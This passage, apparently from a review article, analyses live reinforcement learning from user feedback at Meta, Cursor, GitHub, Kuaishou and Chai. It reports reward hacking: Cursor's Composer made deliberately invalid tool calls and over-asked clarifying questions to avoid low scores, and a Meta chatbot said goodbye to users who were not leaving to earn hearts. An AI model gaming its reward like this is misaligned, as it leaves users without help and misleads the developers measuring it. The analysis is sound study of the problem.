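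To build a reward model, the researchers used records of advertisers testing several human-written texts for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so any difference in click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) came from the text or from chance. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each and marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as preferred. They then trained the reward model on about 7 million of these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

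They also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts than the model trained on pairs, probably because much of the variation in raw rates has nothing to do with wording. If restaurant ads usually get more clicks than property ads, a model can predict rates fairly well just by recognising the business. That doesn't help it choose between two ads for the same restaurant, so a model trained on pairs has to learn from the wording. The finished tool has to make the same kind of choice, between rewrites of one ad.

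The reward model picked the better text in only about 57 per cent of unseen pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of its errors probably reflect noise in the data. At a click-through rate of 3 per cent, a text with 2,000 views gets about 60 clicks, and chance will often move that number up or down by 8, so many pairs of equally good texts will have an arbitrary winner. A reward model that is right only slightly more often than chance can still help, because PPO averages its scores over many generated texts.

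Jiang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and the usual KL penalty. They also penalised every token, because the model tended to write overly long ads. This did not prevent over-optimisation. After a certain number of training steps, the reward kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose which version to keep, they monitored a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare a small number of outputs.

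### Ten weeks on Facebook

The trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States, of whom 17,217 got AdLlama and the rest the imitation model. For each advertiser, Jiang and colleagues measured the click-through rate of all ads created in that period that aimed to prompt an action, such as a purchase or a sign-up. They included ads whose creators ignored the tool's suggestions, which keeps the comparison fair because advertisers who accept AI text may differ from those who don't.

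AdLlama raised the click-through rate by an estimated 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of views, after adjustment for past performance, budget, industry and other characteristics. The p-value was 0.0296, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3 per cent of the time if the models were equally good. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent. Without the adjustments, the rates were 3.04 and 3.44 per cent, a relative gain of about 13 per cent. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

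Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that advertisers were more willing to use AdLlama's suggestions. The increase also complicates the main result, because Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing versions, and more versions could therefore raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

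The two models differed only in the reinforcement learning, so the gain can be attributed to it, which was not possible in the early reports on chat assistants. Both models descended from Llama 2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, so the trial measured the value of an additional round based on clicks. The only comparison was with supervised imitation of curated examples, which used no performance data. Training on the preferred texts alone, or running DPO on the same pairs, might have produced much of the gain at lower cost.

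Meta trained AdLlama in a single offline round, using stored results for ads that people had written. The training data included no clicks on the model's own ads, so the model could not learn by trial whether an unfamiliar style worked. Jiang and colleagues also note that the reward did not account for whether an advertiser would choose a text, how creative the text was, or how varied Facebook's ads would be if many advertisers used the same model.

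A more basic limitation is that the researchers did not measure sales, which are what advertisers generally want. They acknowledge that clicks stand in for conversions, such as purchases, and that conversions are so rare that their rate is much noisier. They still describe the higher click-through rate as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. If AdLlama's wording attracted curious people who had no intention of buying, clicks would rise by more than revenue.

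### Teaching a model when to stay silent

In a code editor, users react to suggestions within seconds. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion breaks the programmer's concentration, so the model also has to detect when it cannot predict the next edit.

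One solution is to put a filter in front of the model. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained its model not to produce unwanted suggestions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

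0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15 and is worth showing, but one with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of −0.15 and is not. A policy that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, and Cursor can move that threshold by changing the rewards. No one has to label the cases in which the model should have shown nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of making further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

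The training algorithm uses the rewards that the model's suggestions received to estimate how to change the model. This estimate is strictly valid only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect new data before the next training step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of work, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model had made 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would have made 79, with 30 accepted and 49 rejected instead of 70. The benefit was fewer interruptions, with no noticeable increase in useful edits. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give neither the original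 acceptance rate nor details of how Cursor compared the two models.

GitHub Copilot has a similar feature called next edit suggestions. GitHub has published A/B results for three releases, each compared with the model then in use. The last column of the table multiplies the two changes, which assumes that both are relative and that the number of requests stayed the same.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
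|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release raised the acceptance rate least, but it was the only one that produced a large increase in accepted suggestions. In May, GitHub was responding to complaints that the model interrupted too often, and the rate rose largely because the model made fewer suggestions. Other developers had asked for a more assertive model. An acceptance rate can't settle this disagreement, and a higher rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at writing code or more selective about when to offer it.

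GitHub's reinforcement learning took its reward from a large reasoning model's grades rather than from acceptances. The model graded each suggestion against written criteria, including how easy the proposed change was to read. GitHub then used A/B tests to decide which models to release. Over the summer before the November release, it tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May model. The model released in November also had shorter prompts, filtered training data and a new base architecture, so its results cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

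### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code in response to a written request. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes additional training on real sessions. Their reason was that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can reproduce the programmer.

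In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If Cursor finds no significant regression, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

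Speed matters here, as with Tab, because the data should come from the model being trained or one almost identical to it. Even with such data, Cursor needs large batches to make progress because the rewards are noisy. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

Jackson and colleagues report that, with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Counting the edits that remain is better than counting those the user accepts, because it excludes code that the programmer accepts and later deletes. But they give no sample size, test duration or margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether changes of 2 or 3 per cent exceed normal variation. Faster responses may also have improved users' mood, which could explain part of the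 fall in dissatisfied messages.

### How models avoided bad scores

Training on real sessions also led Composer into two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so those calls were never penalized. When Composer made a valid attempt at a task it would probably fail, it usually earned a negative reward, which made such attempts less likely. Over time, Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

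Composer's policy, like Tab's, could avoid an expected loss by taking an action with zero reward. Cursor wanted Tab to do this by showing no suggestion, but in Composer the zero-reward action was a malfunction that left the user without help.

In the second hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so risky code could lower its score, but asking a question instead carried no such penalty. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants the agent to check ambiguous requests before changing anything. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, even when Composer was asking too much and editing too little. Without a change, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function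 to stabilise the editing rate, although Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but less likely to go unnoticed, because real users are trying to get work done and will react to bad behaviour. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet. Both hacks arose in a live product with real users, and both times the reward failed to reflect a result that users would have disliked. Cursor noticed the problem with clarifying questions from a chart of editing rates, which it was monitoring separately from the reward.

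GitHub ran into a different hack while training the model for ordinary code completions, which fill in text at the cursor. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub had built the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, but concluded that too much emphasis on this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves very little work.

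GitHub therefore also began to track accepted and retained characters, the text that a programmer accepts and leaves in place. The new completion model raised this measure by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. These gains look larger than Composer's but are harder to attribute to reinforcement learning, because GitHub had also trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, fine-tuned it on synthetic examples and reduced latency by 35 per cent. Counting retained characters has its own weakness, because a long-winded solution scores higher than a short one.

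Cursor saw similar side effects in simulated training. During the reinforcement learning for Composer 2, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor added rewards for particular behaviours in response. Its report also describes rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as creating to-do lists and not finishing the items.

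Adding more rewards does not always help when a task is long. In a later post on Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that a single mistaken tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so training does little to correct it. Cursor inserted a written hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and looked at how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model towards those new probabilities for that step only. This feedback is more precise than a score, but someone first has to identify the behaviour to correct.

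### A reward model or the users' own signals

AdLlama learned from a reward model trained on clicks, while Tab learned directly from acceptances. Kuaishou compared the two approaches in a live product. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends short videos to the platform's 400 million daily users. The system represents each video as three codes and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words, so Kuaishou can train it with methods related to PPO and GRPO.

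Kuaishou's direct reward is based mainly on viewing time. Longer videos get longer views, so the system compares each view with the same user's past views of videos of similar length. A view longer than 90 per cent of those scores 0.9. Views with scores in the top quarter of each training batch get a reward of +1, views of videos that the user marked with "dislike" get −1, and the rest are left out of training. The alternative, a reward model that combines several objectives, has to score newly generated recommendations, which takes so much computation that Kuaishou could do it for only 1 per cent of users.

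The table gives the results in Kuaishou's main app, as changes relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

| Measure | Reward model | Users' signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

Kuaishou treats time in the app as the most important measure, and the two rewards hardly differ on it. For someone who spends 100 minutes a day in the app, an increase of 0.299 per cent is about 18 seconds, and the advantage of the users' signals over the reward model is less than 2 seconds. Most of the gain in both versions could come from OneRec-V2's new architecture. OneRec-V1 already used reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the reward-model version of OneRec-V2 differed from it mainly in architecture. The comparison had no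 version without reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning with either reward added.

The report also includes a second test of the version trained on users' signals, with the same settings. Time in the app rose by 0.227 per cent in that test, compared with 0.299 per cent in the first. In Kuaishou Lite, a second app, the two figures were 0.353 and 0.213 per cent. The results differ more between these two tests of the same method than between the two rewards, so they give no good reason to prefer either reward for increasing viewing time.

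The results for likes and comments are more convincing. The reward model increased both by more than the users' signals did, in both apps and against every test of the users' signals. Kuaishou attributes this to the reward model combining several objectives, while the reward taken directly from users' signals consisted mainly of viewing time. Each method improved what its reward measured, and the choice between them depends on how much Kuaishou values comments relative to viewing time.

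Kuaishou also tested whether a model should learn from responses to its own recommendations. When one version learned only from responses to videos that the older recommendation system had chosen, comments in the main app fell by 5.0 per cent. Comments rose by 6.4 per cent with a version that used about the same amount of data but included responses to OneRec's own recommendations. A similar reversal occurred in Kuaishou Lite. These results support Cursor's insistence on fresh data and agree with Anthropic's finding that comparisons of recent models' answers produced a better assistant.

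The full release of OneRec-V2 used only the users' signals. Over one week it increased time in the app by 0.467 per cent in the main app and 0.741 per cent in Kuaishou Lite, but a measure of seven-day retention rose by only 0.069 and 0.034 per cent. When Kuaishou sent all of a test group's requests to the new system, views of "cold-start" videos, those with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7 per cent in the main app and 36.7 per cent in Kuaishou Lite. The new architecture may be partly responsible, but a reward based on watch time also does not reflect the interests of new creators, whom a platform needs over time.

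Rewards based on user feedback avoid hacks that exploit errors in a reward model, because no such model is used. The report's broader statement that they can avoid reward hacking is too strong, since Composer used broken tool calls to exploit the rules that converted real users' behaviour into rewards.

### Frequent signals and distant goals

A plausible explanation for these results is that training on feedback works best when the outcome is frequent, easy to measure and close to what people want. Tab fits this description because users respond to its suggestions many times an hour, the editor records every response, and a rejected suggestion really is a small nuisance. Ad clicks are also frequent, but they are further from what the advertiser is paying for. Kuaishou's two rewards moved different metrics in the expected directions, which supports the part of the explanation about measurement.

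None of the companies tested the explanation directly by training one model on a frequent outcome and another on a rare one. Companies that tried rare outcomes and failed would have had little reason to publish. GitHub's next edit suggestions also fit the explanation poorly, because the reward came from an AI grader and the results still resembled Tab's. However, GitHub used user behaviour to reject weak candidate models, which may have helped as much as a behavioural reward would have. A company with reliable A/B tests might manage with an imperfect reward if it is willing to discard most of the models it trains.

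The conditions can also conflict. Purchases would have been closer to advertisers' goals than clicks, but Jiang and colleagues found them too sparse to use. Kuaishou chose viewing time because it was the densest signal available. Jackson and colleagues expect the same trade-off as coding agents take on longer tasks. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get feedback less often, but the feedback should be clearer because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

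Even in coding, users can accept output that does not serve them well. A programmer may accept code that runs today but is difficult to change next year, and an edit may remain in a codebase because nobody has looked at it since. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared changes in open-source projects that adopted Cursor with changes over the same period in projects that had not. Adoption increased the number of lines added by about 28.6 per cent on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. Code complexity and warnings from automated code checks also rose, and these increases lasted.

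The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, and the researchers studied the whole product, so the results cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning. The researchers also caution that the findings may not apply to other assistants or to private software, and Cursor's models have changed considerably since. But the study measured a problem that neither acceptance nor persistence would reveal. If the reward is based on whether edits persist, needlessly complex code counts as a success until someone removes it.

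## Live tests in chat products

Chat users rarely signal approval as clearly as a programmer who accepts an edit by pressing Tab. Some leave without comment once they have their answer, while others stay for an hour because they enjoy the conversation. Developers of chat products have therefore tried to learn from things users already do, such as sending another message, asking for a different reply, tapping a heart or coming back the next day.

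Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early live test in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a reward model on the behaviour of Chai's users, then measured its effect on conversation length and on how many people returned.

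### Long conversations and return visits at Chai

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. Irvine and colleagues did not train it further. At each turn the chatbot generated four candidate replies, a smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 4, so the tests measured how well the reward model selected replies, not the effects of training a policy against it.

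The researchers tried three ways of labelling a reply as good: the user kept talking, the user did not regenerate it, or both. They randomly assigned new users to one of the three resulting reward models, or to the chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
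| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting that users would continue the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Predicting that users would not regenerate a reply hardly lengthened conversations, but the retention gain was twice as large. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the two larger gains is uncertain, though the gain from predicting continuation is probably the smallest. Longer conversations may not bring more return visits because people also send messages to correct a chatbot or complain about it, which gives them no reason to come back.

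The paper's abstract claims that conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and that this raised retention by more than 30 per cent. In the 30-day test, however, the version with the 30 per cent gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent. The gains are also relative, so 30 per cent could mean a rise from 10 users in 100 to 13, or from 1 to 1.3.

Users' explicit ratings were less useful than their behaviour. Users gave 84 per cent of rated replies the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.5. A model that predicted ratings of at least three stars, and so mainly learned what to avoid, lengthened them by 9.8 per cent. Chai also deliberately delayed replies, which shortened conversations by 3 per cent for a one-second delay and 6 per cent for a two-second delay. An A/B test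 of a better but slower model can therefore understate the improvement in its replies. The paper still has placeholders in place of some results, which suggests that nobody checked it closely before publication.

### A heart as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on Love Reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one.

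The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to return. When the share of a user's first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for a thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people may both give hearts and return because they already like the product. Users gave hearts to only one in a thousand replies, so a 10-point increase would be very large. Even if hearts caused people to return, a 28 per cent increase from that base, or 0.028 percentage points, would raise the odds by only about 0.02 per cent.

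Han and colleagues trained a reward model called P[Love], based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Each of its million training examples was a single reply labelled yes or no, unlike the pairs used in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss was −log p for a reply that had received a heart and −log(1 − p) for one that had not, where p is the predicted probability of a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10 per cent.

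On later conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without 85 per cent of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users rarely give refusals a heart. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

Before training on P[Love], they checked whether it could predict the results of live tests. They took ten earlier models, none trained to attract Love Reactions, and averaged the P[Love] scores of each model's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love Reactions in A/B tests. With only ten models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship was probably strong. But these models had never had a chance to exploit the reward model's errors, so the relationship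 might not hold for models trained on P[Love].

A later study at Meta gives another reason for caution. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They compared its scores with live results for 489 pairs of models or settings from 27 experiments. They measured agreement using F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that were predicted.

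On 286 of these pairs, including some used in development, the classifier's raw score reached an F1 of 75.8 per cent. On 113 pairs from eight later experiments, its F1 fell to 34.3 per cent, and the score pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times. A composite measure, which used a formula fixed beforehand to convert offline signals into a predicted live effect, reached 81.1 per cent on the later pairs and never pointed the wrong way. Hearts and return visits are different signals, so this doesn't refute the correlation of 0.95, but it does show that an offline score can match one set of experiments well and mislead on the next.

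### Three models and many goodbyes

For the live test of P[Love], Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both learned from annotators' comparisons. They trained each version by repeated rejection sampling, with four candidate replies per prompt and a KL penalty. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions.

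| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love Reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts, as intended. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed.

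Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only the differences between reward scores are meaningful. If the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's reply about 56 times in 100. The same calculation gives about 52 times in 100 for the moderate version.

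The rise in goodbyes was a case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, and the last reply in such a conversation tends to be a farewell. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. P[Love] learned this association but not its cause, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

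In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version says goodbye every time. The researchers saw this repetition only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version also nearly tripled its use of "bye". Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

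Shorter conversations could also have inflated the main result, because the Love Reaction rate is the number of hearts divided by the number of prompts. Suppose 100 conversations contain 1,000 prompts and one heart, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If each conversation shrinks from ten prompts to nine, the rate rises by 11 per cent with no extra hearts, which is more than the moderate version's gain. Han and colleagues do not report conversation lengths, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

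They suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two together. This should allow a goodbye when the user really is leaving, since a helpfulness reward model would probably accept one then. They had not yet tested the idea.

### Counting one-in-a-thousand events

Each group in the Love Reaction test contributed a million prompts. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, that means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues tested the differences with

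z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/N),

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, p̄ is their average and N is the number of prompts in each group. For the moderate version the difference is 0.000097 and the denominator is about 0.000046, so z is about 2.1. This just exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. For the aggressive version z is about 5.9.

The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and each user can send many prompts. Someone who likes giving hearts may give several, while most people never give any. A thousand hearts from 300 people are weaker evidence than the same number from a thousand people.

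Statisticians call this variance inflation. If every user sends m prompts and the correlation between two prompts from the same user is ρ, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the one in the formula. The moderate version's result would lose significance at an inflation of about 1.17, which is (2.12/1.96)². With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough. The aggressive version's result would remain significant up to an inflation of about 9, which would require a correlation near 0.9 with ten prompts per user.

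Meta's more aggressive training therefore almost certainly increased hearts per message. The evidence that the moderate version did so is weak, even though the researchers recommend this version as a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness.

### Fifteen versions of a character model

Meta avoided this statistical problem in a larger series of tests by measuring variation between users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024. It deployed eight more by the following spring, testing each for seven days against the model then in use.

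In each cycle, Meta sampled recent conversations and asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging. It trained a reward model on their choices and used it for rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Because most of the reward came from annotators and users mostly just supplied the conversations, the project was closer to ordinary RLHF than the Love Reaction study was.

Meta tracked two live metrics. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period's days on which a user engaged with the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at all. Depth can mislead because it excludes people who don't use the product. For example, 50 people might send an average of 20 messages each. If a new model causes ten who would have sent two each to leave, total messages fall by 2 per cent, but depth rises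 by more than 22 per cent. A rise in depth is therefore more reliable when breadth has risen too.

The table gives the results after launch, with approximate 95 per cent margins. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
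|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

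Nie and colleagues report that, of the eight models, seven improved breadth, seven improved depth and six improved both. Four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth (version 14) and 19.4 per cent in depth (version 13). Few published projects have such a long run of controlled tests, and gains of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

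How much of the gain came from preference training is harder to determine. Version 9 let users request images, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7 per cent lift in breadth over a text-only model, about as much as version 9 gained in total. In version 10 the model began to create images without a request, which they describe as the main driver of engagement in that release. The larger gains of versions 11, 13 and 14 have no alternative explanation as obvious as this, but each release also changed the training data and other parts of the recipe.

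The weekly tests also cannot show how long the gains lasted. People may talk more to a new model simply because it is different. Total engagement rose over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues caution that model updates were not the only cause.

The model lost some general ability, even though Meta had mixed in general training data to limit such losses. Version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0 per cent for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 70B. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6 per cent and Llama scored 86.0. By version 14 the MATH score had recovered to 58.7 per cent, but MBPP had fallen to 55.8. People chatting to a fictional character may never notice these losses, but they would matter in a general assistant.

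The characters got better at staying in character. When testers mildly provoked them, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that engagement need not conflict with following instructions. But nearly all the improvement came before launch, and annotators had been marking and rewriting replies that broke the instructions.

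### The failure of version 12

In the live test of version 12, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9 per cent, even though the version had the best result of any release on one of Meta's main offline measures. The reward model had scored its replies higher than version 11's on 70.7 per cent of prompts from user traffic.

Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimisation, with the policy fitted too closely to the kind of user conversations used to train the reward model. An earlier warning sign was that the win rate on internal traffic had dropped to 43.7 per cent, meaning the reward model scored the old version higher more often than the new one on those prompts.

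Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, ideally at 60 per cent, and that a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to this limit, but they report a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user traffic for version 14, which went on to achieve the largest breadth gain of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 per cent and done well.

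The gap between the win rates separates the failure from the successes more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 points for version 14 and less than 6 for every other version. But one clear failure is too few to set a reliable cut-off for either measure. A limit on the win rate may still be sensible, because it is easy to take a smaller step and test again a few weeks later.

The report also links version 12's decline to heavy emoji use, but its evidence is again inconsistent. The text describes a sharp rise in versions 11 and 12, while the detailed results show emojis in 16.7 per cent of version 12's replies, down from 22.7 per cent in version 8.

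### Old data and misleading signals

Meta's reward models quickly became less accurate on new data. In live chats with characters, a model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 matched the annotators' choice about 61 per cent of the time on September data, but only 50 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on the October, November and December batches. Retraining on each new batch raised accuracy on that batch to between 63 and 67 per cent. On replies in stored conversations, the September model's accuracy fell further, from 72.5 per cent on September data to between 56 and 58 per cent on the later batches, but stayed above chance.

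Reinforcement learning also worked better with recent prompts. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with its latest release and the other on conversations with earlier releases. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent more engagement depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. This extends the earlier findings from Anthropic, Cursor and Kuaishou to social chat. Replacing an online form of DPO with GRPO also raised breadth by 1.5 per cent.

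Meta had difficulty choosing which prompts to train on. It first looked for conversations where the model's replies had low average scores, on the theory that these were the hard cases. But scores for different prompts are not comparable, and longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. As a result, role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times as often as they should have. Meta switched to prompts where the scores of several replies to the same message varied most, because the model could produce both good and bad replies to them and so had something to learn.

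Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. They decided against using these as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies for rejection sampling. They had found four biases:

- People often ignore a useful clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
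- A thumbs-up tends to come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments. This rewards flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.
- Positive reactions are much more common in some activities than in others. A model can predict them by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging the reply.
- A user who is already happy may reward a mediocre reply, and the reward model learns to read the user's mood from earlier messages.

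All four biases arise because a reaction reflects the user's whole situation, while training assigns it to one reply. The second bias, the tendency to react at the end of a conversation, matches the goodbyes in the Love Reaction study. The two projects used different signals and products, so this tendency is probably general to chat rather than specific to the heart button.

Unwanted habits can come from the training prompts as well as the reward model. Meta removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and they began cleaning the training prompts as well.

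Copying explains why emojis appear in replies, but it is less clear why they become more common during training. The reward model may have scored cheerful wording higher, and such wording tends to come with emojis even when the reward model cannot detect them. Repeating the training with emojis removed from the prompts and everything else unchanged would help distinguish the two explanations.

Training on annotators' comparisons could also produce unwanted behaviour. Meta found that its reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, and the characters often answered them in English. Meta corrected this by collecting more comparisons and examples. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

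### Whether engagement benefits users

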